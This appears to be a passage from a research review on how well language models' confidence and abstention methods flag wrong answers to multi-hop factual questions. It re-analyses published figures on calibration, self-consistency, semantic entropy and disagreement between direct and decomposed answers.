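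Madhwal and colleagues measured agreement and error detection, not calibration. They avoided asking models how confident they were, because such reports may be unfaithful. One could still convert agreement into a probability. On Bamboogle, GPT-5.1's direct answer was right 94% of the time when it agreed with the decomposed answer and 14% of the time when it did not. Used as confidences, those two figures would be perfectly calibrated on Bamboogle, but only because they come from the same questions. On MuSiQue, where the model gets far fewer answers right, they could be far from its actual accuracy.

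### Where a confidence figure comes from

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) instead uses perplexity, which averages over the tokens. Both methods measure confidence in a particular wording. If a model gives "UK" a probability of 50% and "United Kingdom" 40%, it is 90% sure of the country, but neither wording has a probability above 50%.

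Post-training can also distort these probabilities. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy was 9 points higher after training on preferences between answers than at the stage before. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that users of closed reasoning models generally cannot see token probabilities.

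Users can get a stated confidence from any model by asking for a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". These confidences used to be poorly calibrated. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, perhaps imitating how people talk, and the average ECE of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna was above 0.377. A model can also state different confidences for the same answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), Yu, Niu and colleagues sampled eight replies to one question from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to report its confidence. Three gave the same correct answer, "Take It Easy", with different confidences.

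A third source is agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, the idea behind self-consistency. It matters here only for an experiment on missing knowledge, described below.

### Combining confidence over three hops

Suppose someone asks a model for the founding year of the university that a museum's architect attended. The model names the architect with 90% confidence, the university with 80% and the year with 70%. At least three methods can combine these figures into a confidence for the final answer.

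The first is to multiply them, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about 50%. This is right if each figure is the true chance of getting that hop right when the earlier hops were right. The second is to take the lowest figure, 70%. This is an upper limit, because the three hops cannot all be right more often than the least reliable one is. (The lower limit is 40%, because the chances of error add up to 10% + 20% + 30% = 60%.) The third is to show the model its sub-answers and ask for a fresh judgement. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes such prompts, which request a confidence at each step and then an overall score. No formula determines the model's answer, so this example assumes 85%, a typical figure for stated confidence.

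The next table compares the three rules under different assumptions about the hops. The last three columns show confidence minus the share of right answers, in percentage points.

| | Chains fully right | Product (50%) | Weakest hop (70%) | Fresh judgement (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidences, independent hops | 50% | 0 | +20 | +35 |
| Accurate confidences, dependent hops | 56% | −5 | +14 | +29 |
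| Each hop 10 points overconfident, independent hops | 34% | +17 | +36 | +51 |

In the second row, half the questions are about famous museums and half about obscure ones. The model gets the three hops right 100%, 95% and 90% of the time for the famous museums, and 80%, 65% and 50% of the time for the obscure ones. The averages are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but the whole chain is right for 85.5% of the famous museums and 26% of the obscure ones, or 56% overall. The product of these averages is too low because it ignores that a model that gets one hop right is more likely to get the others right. The product would be accurate if the model reported different confidences for the two kinds of museum.

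In the third row, the model is right only 80%, 70% and 60% of the time at the three hops. An error of 10 points per hop becomes 17 points in the product. The error is larger if the model's confidence is 95% at every hop, as it would be for many models, and it is right 70% of the time at each. The product is then 86%, but all three hops are right only 34% of the time, so an error of 25 points per hop becomes 51 points.

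Dependence between hops makes the product too low and overconfidence makes it too high, so the two errors can cancel. A product that looks well calibrated on one set of questions may be poorly calibrated on another where they don't cancel. The product will also be too low when a wrong hop can still lead to the right answer.

The choice of rule also affects error detection. Suppose a second question has hop confidences of 95%, 95% and 60%. The product rule gives it 54%, which ranks it above the museum question, while the weakest-hop rule ranks it below. Rescaling the confidences afterwards would not settle which order is better. Whichever rule is used, the result is a confidence in the answer reached through the steps, so it does not measure how reliable the direct answer is when the two differ.

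### Asking for confidence at each step

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing such a method in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They told four ordinary chat models, each with about 32 billion parameters, to split their reasoning into four steps and state a confidence after each one. They used only the last figure, which should reflect everything the model had written by then. The questions came from TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions, and NonambigQA, which contains unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google.

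ECE was lower than when asking for a single confidence in seven of eight comparisons, and about 0.02 lower on average across all eight. But AUROC also fell in six of them, so the confidence scores were usually worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues tried a similar prompt on four reasoning models and found it no better than asking for an answer and a confidence. Neither study gave the models sub-questions that had been checked, and most of the questions did not require several facts to answer.

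A fresh judgement of confidence may work better when the model reads the reasoning critically. Mei and colleagues gave a model's written reasoning to a new instance of the same model and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. When they told it to look for flaws, ECE fell for DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, most clearly on SimpleQA. Without that instruction, average ECE on SimpleQA rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reviewing its own reasoning, and the share of its answers with a confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled. These models date from early 2025, so the differences between them may not hold for current models.

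### When reasoning helps

The strongest evidence that reasoning improves calibration on factual recall also comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base model, using 1,000 questions from each of the two sets. Every model had to work through the question, assess its answer and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

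| Chat model → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

AUROC also rose in all six comparisons. Accuracy fell in four of them, so better recall cannot explain these improvements. When an overconfident model gets fewer answers right at the same confidence, its ECE rises. Here ECE fell, so the reasoning models must have been less confident.

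Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to "slow thinking", in which a model considers other answers and goes back over its reasoning. Writing out steps does not explain it, because the chat models also reasoned step by step. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen answered Cleisthenes. The researchers cut its reasoning off at many points and asked for its confidence at each. Its confidence rose when it added a supporting detail, fell when it raised Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it ruled him out.

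They then had GPT-4.1 edit the model's reasoning and asked the model to answer again from the edited text. On TriviaQA, the results were:

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Reasoning that went straight to the answer left ECE about as high as no reasoning, though it did help separate right answers from wrong ones. A fixed list of sub-questions also leads straight from one fact to the next, and nothing in it prompts the model to consider other possible architects. Sub-questions would therefore probably do little to lower ECE unless the model also considers alternatives at each hop. The comparison is loose, however, because a model answering real sub-questions might express the kind of doubts that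 GPT-4.1 edited out.

Prompting can produce some of the same benefit. Adding three examples of slow thinking to the prompt lowered GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029. But listing alternatives alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Yoon and colleagues asked the chat models for four candidate answers, each with a confidence, ECE rose in all eight comparisons.

### When more reasoning makes a model overconfident

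Mei and colleagues found the opposite effect when they had the same model reason for longer. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy slightly and ECE much more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several implicit steps, neither changed much.

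They also looked at questions from all their datasets that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence. Extra reasoning raised it by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so both models became more confident in answers that were still wrong.

These results can be reconciled because Yoon and colleagues compared different models, while Mei and colleagues changed how long one model reasoned. Yoon and colleagues also forced reasoning models to continue after they had finished, by adding "Wait," but this did not reliably improve calibration further. Some reasoning seems to help a model find alternative answers, but further reasoning may only add arguments for the answer it has already chosen.

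*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning on exam questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Models probably reason for longer when a question is hard, and their confidence partly reflects that difficulty. The finding therefore doesn't show what happens when a model is made to spend more time on the same question.

It also matters whether reasoning can find the answer. More reasoning may solve a science problem, and an overconfident model's ECE then falls simply because the model is right more often. But more reasoning cannot supply a date the model never learned.

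### Training changes when confidence is useful

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways and measured its token-level confidence before, during and after reasoning. One version was trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and learned from the stronger model's token probabilities. All the test problems were in mathematics.

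One group of researchers measured a model's confidence by how strongly it favoured a few possible next tokens. They first took this measurement before the model began reasoning and used it to predict which problems the model would solve. Later, they sampled many complete solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest average confidence, and took a majority vote among those.

| | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
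|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-trained model tended to be more confident on problems it later failed than on those it solved (AUROC 0.320). Yet its confidence in finished solutions was the only confidence score that clearly improved the vote. The distilled model's confidence, by contrast, was useful early on and misleading later.

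These experiments test how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not whether a model that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time, and they don't directly test recall. But they suggest that the best time to read a model's confidence in a sub-answer depends on how the model was trained. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidences before and after reasoning. Although the model was trained on mathematics problems, its calibration also improved on TriviaQA and GPQA.

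### Does missing knowledge cause miscalibration?

If models are overconfident because they lack facts, supplying the facts should reduce their overconfidence. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA with and without the relevant passages, which were mixed with irrelevant ones. They sampled 16 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy H of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are. They defined confidence as exp(−H), which equals 1 if all 16 answers agree, 1/2 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 1/16 if they all differ.

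| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no passages | 24% | 0.305 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, with passages | 67% | 0.075 | 0.76 |
| MuSiQue, with passages | 33% | 0.157 | 0.70 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, with passages | 49% | 0.191 | 0.68 |

The passages cut expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA by three-quarters, though AUROC also fell. ECE fell because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. Average confidence was at most 54% without the passages and at least 60% with them, since it can differ from accuracy by no more than ECE.

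The prompt with passages also told the model to reason step by step, while the one without asked for a short, direct answer. A cleaner experiment would test both instructions with and without passages. Supplying the facts did not solve the problem on MuSiQue or 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions. On those datasets, the model could still misread the passages or combine them wrongly, and give much the same wrong answer each time.

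Yu and colleagues also found that calibration can improve even when the model still lacks the facts. They trained the model on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without passages, sampling eight answers to each. Right answers earned one reward for being right and another for agreeing with the other samples, while wrong answers earned a reward for disagreeing with them. On new HotpotQA questions, accuracy barely changed, from 23.6% to 24.4%, but ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Training that rewarded only right answers left ECE at 0.301, since it did not reward the model for varying its wrong answers.

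The model gets many closed-book questions wrong because it lacks the knowledge to answer them, but that doesn't fully explain its high confidence in those wrong answers. Training greatly reduced this confidence without teaching the model many more correct answers. Splitting a question adds no facts, so if it improves calibration, it must do so as this training did, by making the model's wrong answers less consistent.

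## What does it show when the direct and the decomposed answer disagree?

Madhwal and colleagues check whether a model's answer changes when they split the question, rather than asking the model how sure it is. They assume that "factual knowledge is typically stable while hallucinations are stochastic", so a model should give the same answer however it is asked if it knows the fact, but its answers should vary between attempts if it is inventing one. *Second Guess* (2026) applies a similar idea to multiple-choice questions. It adds an "I don't know" option and treats a model that then changes its choice as uncertain.

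Part of this idea doesn't depend on how models store facts. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so two right answers must match, but two wrong ones can easily differ. This reasoning holds only if the wrong answers vary, and two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same.

Madhwal and colleagues found that accuracy and agreement rise together across models and question sets, with a correlation of up to 0.98. The same arithmetic explains part of this, because two correct answers to a question have to agree. GPT-5.1 got 86% of Mintaka questions right directly and 87% with all the sub-questions, so it must have been right both times on at least 73% of them. The correlation shows that more accurate models contradict themselves less often, but it doesn't show how far to trust any one answer.

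"Stochastic" may also be the wrong word for the errors of strong models. Madhwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 the same direct MuSiQue questions seven times each. Of the questions it had got wrong, only about 5% did not get the same answer at least four times. When the model worked through the sub-questions, its final answer changed for nearly 60% of the questions it had got wrong. Four out of seven is a low threshold for consistency, but the gap between 5% and 60% is large enough to suggest that these wrong answers depend more on how the question is asked than on chance.

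### When a model is certain, wrong and knows better

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give wrong answers with high certainty even when they know the right one. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts, five of which involved some randomness. They then put the same question inside a longer prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains small spelling mistakes. They treated a wrong answer to the longer prompt as an error about something the model knew.

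Researchers measured a model's certainty by the probability of its answer's first token, the gap between its two likeliest tokens, and the spread of meanings over repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Models were still more certain than that threshold in 10% to 40% of their errors. This held for models from three families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on two sets of closed-book questions. Instruction tuning seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

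Some of these errors also recurred across the two prompts. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of errors made with certainty under both prompts by the number made with certainty under either. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on one question set, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Other models and measures gave overlaps between 7% and 36%, always above chance.

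The premise can fail in two ways. A model that gives a correct answer six times out of six can fail to give it when a child seems to be asking, and a wrong answer can be both certain and repeatable. But most of the certain errors under one prompt did not recur under the other, and errors about known facts were fairly rare. The Alice and Bob prompt is also a somewhat unfair test. It describes Alice as the smarter of the two and has the model answer as Bob, who only needs to pass, so some of the errors may be acting. The child prompt doesn't have this problem. Neither prompt splits the question, so the study shows that known answers can change with the wording but doesn't measure how often they change with sub-questions.

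Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out another kind of error, where the model is certain of a wrong answer and doesn't know the right one. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty, so it can include these errors. They matter more for comparing direct and decomposed answers, because a model that is certain of a wrong answer may well repeat it however it is prompted.

### What the reliability multiplier measures

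Madhwal and colleagues summarise the value of agreement with a figure they call the reliability multiplier:

reliability multiplier = right direct answers that agree with the decomposed answer ÷ right direct answers that don't

For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, using the assistive form, the multiplier is 5.3. It measures how often the two forms agree when the answer is right. A user can't work out from it how often an agreed answer is right, because the formula doesn't include wrong answers. A multiplier of 5.3 therefore doesn't mean that agreed answers are right 5.3 times for every time they are wrong, or 84% of the time.

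Two more published figures are enough to work that out. GPT-5.1 got 53.9% of the questions right directly, and its two answers agreed on 64.9% of them. The multiplier splits the 53.9% in the ratio 5.3 to 1:

right but disagreeing = 53.9 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 8.6%

right and agreeing = 53.9 − 8.6 ≈ 45.3%

Agreement covers 64.9% of all questions, so wrong answers that agree make up 64.9 − 45.3 = 19.6%. The remaining 26.5% are wrong and disagree. The same steps work for a small model, Qwen3 8B, which has an accuracy of 11.7%, an agreement rate of 12.8% and a multiplier of 0.6:

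| MuSiQue, assistive form | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answers agree | 45.3% | 4.4% |
| Right, answers disagree | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Wrong, answers agree | 19.6% | 8.4% |
| Wrong, answers disagree | 26.5% | 79.9% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 70% | 34% |
| Disputed answers that are right | 24% | 8% |

When GPT-5.1's direct and decomposed answers agree, they are therefore right about 70% of the time, not 84%. If the model had repeated every wrong answer by both routes, the multiplier would still be 5.3, but agreed answers would be right only about half the time.

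Agreement is a good sign for Qwen3 8B, even though its multiplier is below one. Its answers are right about four times as often when the direct and decomposed answers agree as when they disagree. The multiplier is low because even the model's right answers usually change when it works through the sub-questions. We learn little from disagreement in this model, because its two answers disagree on 87% of questions. Learning that they disagree lowers the chance that an answer is right from 12% to 8%, while for GPT-5.1 the chance falls from 54% to 24%.

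The multiplier can also rank question sets wrongly. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on four other sets, worked out in the same way:

| | Multiplier | Agreed answers that are right | Disputed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.4 | 85% | 33% |
| FRAMES | 9.5 | 82% | 33% |
| CRAG | 12.4 | 74% | 26% |
| Mintaka | 42.0 | 90% | 31% |

CRAG has a higher multiplier than HotpotQA, but when the direct and decomposed answers agree, they are less likely to be right on CRAG because the model repeats more of its errors there.

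Very high multipliers depend on a few questions. The highest, 50.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, corresponds to about 250 right answers that agreed and 5 that disagreed. A sixth that disagreed would lower it to about 42. On Bamboogle, GPT-5.1's multiplier of 20.2 implies about five right answers that disagreed, but the precision and recall published for the same comparison imply two, which would make the multiplier 51. The proportions in the table are less sensitive to a few questions, though those for answers that disagreed on Mintaka come from only 19 cases.

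### Which of the two answers is right?

Madhwal and colleagues also sorted what they call the inconsistent cases of their two strongest models by which answer was right:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decomposed answer right ("helped") | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the direct answer right ("hurt") | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 67.1% | 66.5% |

They read the last row as knowledge gaps, which would mean that about two-thirds of disagreements come from facts the model lacks.

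That is probably too high, because the breakdown seems to include cases that are not disagreements. The percentages for the six question sets fit totals of 471 cases for GPT-5.1 and 526 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these totals reproduce the overall percentages exactly. But the published agreement rates imply only about 282 and 305 disagreements. For Gemini, 526 is almost exactly the number of questions that at least one of the two forms got wrong. The "both wrong" row therefore seems to include questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Without them, the shares would be roughly:

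| Estimate for true disagreements | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decomposed answer right | 26% | 29% |
| Only the direct answer right | 29% | 29% |
| Both wrong | 45% | 42% |

(The counts behind this breakdown don't match the four cells above exactly. On MuSiQue, they put the right answers that changed at 30, where the multiplier implies 24.)

If the estimate is correct, withholding both answers when they disagree means withholding a correct one more than half the time. But the disagreement doesn't show which answer to keep. Always switching to the decomposed answer would correct about 72 of GPT-5.1's wrong answers but replace 83 right ones with wrong ones. For Gemini, both numbers would be 88.

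### Three disagreements up close

The FRAMES question about home runs identifies Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson only by description, as the player with the best slugging percentage of 1954 and the first African American in Major League Baseball. Asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142. Given the sub-questions, it identified both players, recalled their totals and reached the reference answer, 519. Withholding "142" would be a success, but "I don't know" would be a poor description of what went wrong, because the model could recall all four facts.

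In another case, the decomposed answer was wrong. Asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave the Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles. When it answered in steps, it identified California but then gave the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. Madhwal and colleagues attribute the error to outdated information, saying that the Wilshire Grand overtook the Salesforce Tower in 2017. But the Salesforce Tower was not finished until 2018 and has never held the record. The confusion more likely comes from the two ways of measuring height. The Wilshire Grand is taller with its spire included (1,100 feet to 1,070), but the Salesforce Tower has the higher roof (970 feet to 928). The model may therefore have accurate information about both buildings and still answer inconsistently.

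GPT-5.1 got the area of Punjab's most populous city wrong both when asked directly and when the question was decomposed, but this may not reflect a gap in its knowledge. The reference answer, 310 km², is the area of Ludhiana, the largest city in the Indian state of Punjab. The direct answer, 159 km², is the area governed by Ludhiana's municipal corporation. The decomposed answer, 1,772 km², is the area of Lahore District, which contains the largest city in the Pakistani province. So the model seems to have recalled a real figure for each Punjab. Even if the question specified the country, the answer would still depend on where one draws the city's boundary.

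These three cases show that a disagreement can come from a mistake in combining facts, from two defensible measures or from an ambiguous question. A missing fact isn't the obvious cause in any of them. A user who sees only the disagreement can't tell these causes from ignorance. The cases are illustrations, not a random sample, and the question about Anwer Ali's grandfather, which the model twice answered with "Unknown", is a much clearer example of missing knowledge.

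### Errors that come back by both routes

Comparing the two answers cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 repeated about 60% of its errors in the assistive form, roughly 34 out of 57. This may be partly because some of the questions have answers that change slowly, and a model that learned an outdated answer would probably give it whether or not the question is decomposed.

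Repeated errors can make up a larger share of all errors than they do on CRAG. GPT-5.1 repeated about 42% of its errors on MuSiQue, half on FRAMES and 68% on Mintaka. It makes few errors on Mintaka, so the repeated ones affect only about 9% of the questions, but the errors that remain on an easy dataset seem to be unusually persistent.

Stronger models also repeat more of their errors. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 8B gave the same wrong answer twice on 8% of all questions. The same calculation gives 11% for Llama 3.3 70B, 13% for Qwen2.5 72B, 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20% for GPT-5.1. These models get far fewer questions wrong than Qwen3 8B, so repeated answers make up a much larger share of their errors. A weak model that lacks a fact may give almost any answer, while a strong one more often settles on one plausible candidate.

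Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern without splitting questions. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. If this continues, repeated questioning will miss a growing share of models' errors as they improve.

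Measures based on the spread of sampled answers separated errors that varied between samples from right answers with an AUROC of about 0.91 on trivia. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.52, no better than chance. This was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of spread. The selection doesn't explain as easily why a probe trained on the model's hidden states also did worse on them, though it still reached 0.79 to 0.86. The hidden states may therefore contain some sign of a self-consistent error that the model's answers don't show.

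An error that a model repeats when resampled may still change when the model gets sub-questions, as many of GPT-5.1's errors did on MuSiQue. But if a model links a famous name to the wrong city, as in the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, a sub-question containing that name will probably trigger the same link, and the error will persist.

A different model is less likely to make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's hidden states, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors on trivia rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, report a similar benefit using only the models' text. They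 tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When one model kept giving the same answer, the models disagreed with each other more if that answer was wrong. Both results suggest that self-consistent errors come more often from quirks of one model's training than from a falsehood that every model has learned.

### False alarms

The reference answer can determine whether a disagreement counts for or against splitting the question. GPT-5.1 dated the opening of the first Starbucks to 31 March 1971 when asked directly and to 30 March when the question was split. The reference answer is 30 March, so the case counts as one where splitting helped. If it had been 31 March, the case would have counted as one where splitting hurt. Starbucks' own page, *Our Original Store*, gives the opening date only as April 1971, which would make both answers wrong.

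The judge that compares the two answers allows the same 5% margin on numbers as the one that grades them, so it can record a disagreement between two right answers. If the reference answer is 100, a direct answer of 96 and a decomposed answer of 104 are both right, but they differ by more than 5%. The breakdown into helped, hurt and both wrong has no category for this case. The judge can also count a right and a wrong answer as agreeing, such as a direct answer of 104 and a decomposed answer of 109.

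Other rules make the judge more lenient and can hide a real conflict. If the decomposed answer lists several alternatives, the two answers count as agreeing when the direct answer matches any one of them. An incomplete list can also count as agreeing with a complete one if the question doesn't ask for a particular number of items.

The judge can also make mistakes, which matter most where disagreements are rare. The FRAMES grader differed from people 4% of the time. At that rate, the judge would get about 12 of the 298 Mintaka comparisons wrong, and GPT-5.1's answers disagreed on only 19. Most of the mistakes would probably be agreeing answers marked as disagreeing, because nearly all the pairs do agree. On MuSiQue, the same error rate would produce about 11 mistakes compared with 99 disagreements, so the mistakes would matter much less.

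## How well does abstaining on disagreement work against other methods?

Disagreement-based abstention, or DBA, turns the comparison between the two answers into a rule. Madhwal and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. Ask the model the whole question and record its direct answer.
2. Ask again with the sub-questions, either all at once (DBA-A, for the assistive form) or in separate calls (DBA-I, for the incremental form).
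3. Have a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide whether the two final answers mean the same thing.
4. If they do, return the direct answer. If they don't, return "I don't know".

The rule needs no training, documents or access to the model's probabilities. It uses the decomposed answer only as a check, so the user never sees that answer, even when it is correct.

Madhwal and colleagues compare DBA with three simpler methods, two of which come from *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023). "Are you sure?" shows the model its own answer and asks for a yes or no, and a "no" counts as abstaining. The second method adds a sentence to the direct prompt, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it isn't sure. It also includes 15 worked examples, made up of 11 questions the model had answered correctly and four it had got wrong, where the reply is "I don't know". The third is self-consistency,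 which collects seven answers to the direct prompt and abstains unless at least four mean the same thing.

The results may understate how well the "I don't know" prompt can work. For every model, 27% of the prompt's examples answer "I don't know", which is about right for GPT-5.1 but far too low for Qwen3 8B, which got 83% of the questions wrong. If the researchers also left in the direct prompt's demand for a best answer, that demand contradicts the instruction to say "I don't know". The prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) avoids this conflict because it asks for "I don't know" only when the model is uncertain and never demands a guess.

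### What changing the structure adds

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) sorts consistency checks into those that resample answers to the same question and those that reword the question. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early example of resampling, draws several more responses from the model and checks whether they support or contradict the original.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which also requires sampling several answers to each question. It is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, and Yu and colleagues turned this entropy into a confidence score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True).

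Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They say the method doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time.

Semantic entropy has not reached 0.790 in every setting. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and no detector was best in every setting. On question answering, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model, while perplexity, which needs only one answer, had 0.67 to 0.76. These results are not directly comparable with the 0.790, because they used five samples instead of ten and some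 of the questions were multiple-choice or came with a passage.

Rewording a question can catch some errors that resampling misses. In *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 repeatedly said that 3691 is not prime and gave false factors, but it correctly said yes when asked whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself. On 250 HotpotQA questions, comparing answers to ten rewordings gave an AUROC of 0.813, against 0.742 for ten resampled answers. Adding a second model raised the rewording AUROC to as much as 0.880. *SAC3* also reports an AUROC above 0.99 on two sets of yes/no questions, but these results mean little because all the questions in each set have the same answer, so flagging every "no" as wrong would give a perfect score on the prime numbers.

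*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) keeps the question the same but starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "I am not sure", then checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

The method of Cohen and colleagues is closest to DBA. One model, the examiner, questions another about a claim the other has made, then decides whether the claim is right. The examiner often splits the claim into parts. For example, when a model claimed that Edmund is the second oldest of the four Pevensie children in the Narnia books, the examiner asked for their birth order, then their ages, then who came second. Cohen and colleagues read 48 examinations by ChatGPT and found questions that split up the claim in about 75% of them.

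However, the model being examined can see its original claim and may give answers that agree with it. When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, one model repeated its earlier claim of eight (there are six). In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. With DBA, the model doesn't see its direct answer when it works through the sub-questions, so it can't adjust its work to match.

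Resampling changes only the random choices a model makes. Rewording changes the cues in the question, but the model still has to combine the facts on its own, and any shortcut from a name in the question to a wrong answer probably remains. Splitting the question makes the model name the bridge entity, which may expose an error that it would repeat under any wording. This would explain why GPT-5.1 repeated nearly all of its MuSiQue errors under the direct prompt but changed many of them when given sub-questions.

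Madhwal and colleagues did not test rewording, semantic entropy or cross-examination, so it is unclear how much of DBA's success comes from the sub-questions and how much from changing the prompt at all. Splitting also works only on questions that have parts, and every extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake that causes a false alarm.

### Scores against the simpler methods

Madhwal and colleagues report results for three main models, GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B, on all six question sets. DBA has a higher F1 than "are you sure?" in 17 of these 18 comparisons. By AUROC, DBA-A and DBA-I each win 16. For GPT-5.1, the scores are as follows, with F1 first and AUROC second:

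| GPT-5.1 | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" allowed | DBA-A | DBA-I | DBA-A plus "are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| CRAG | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
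| FRAMES | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
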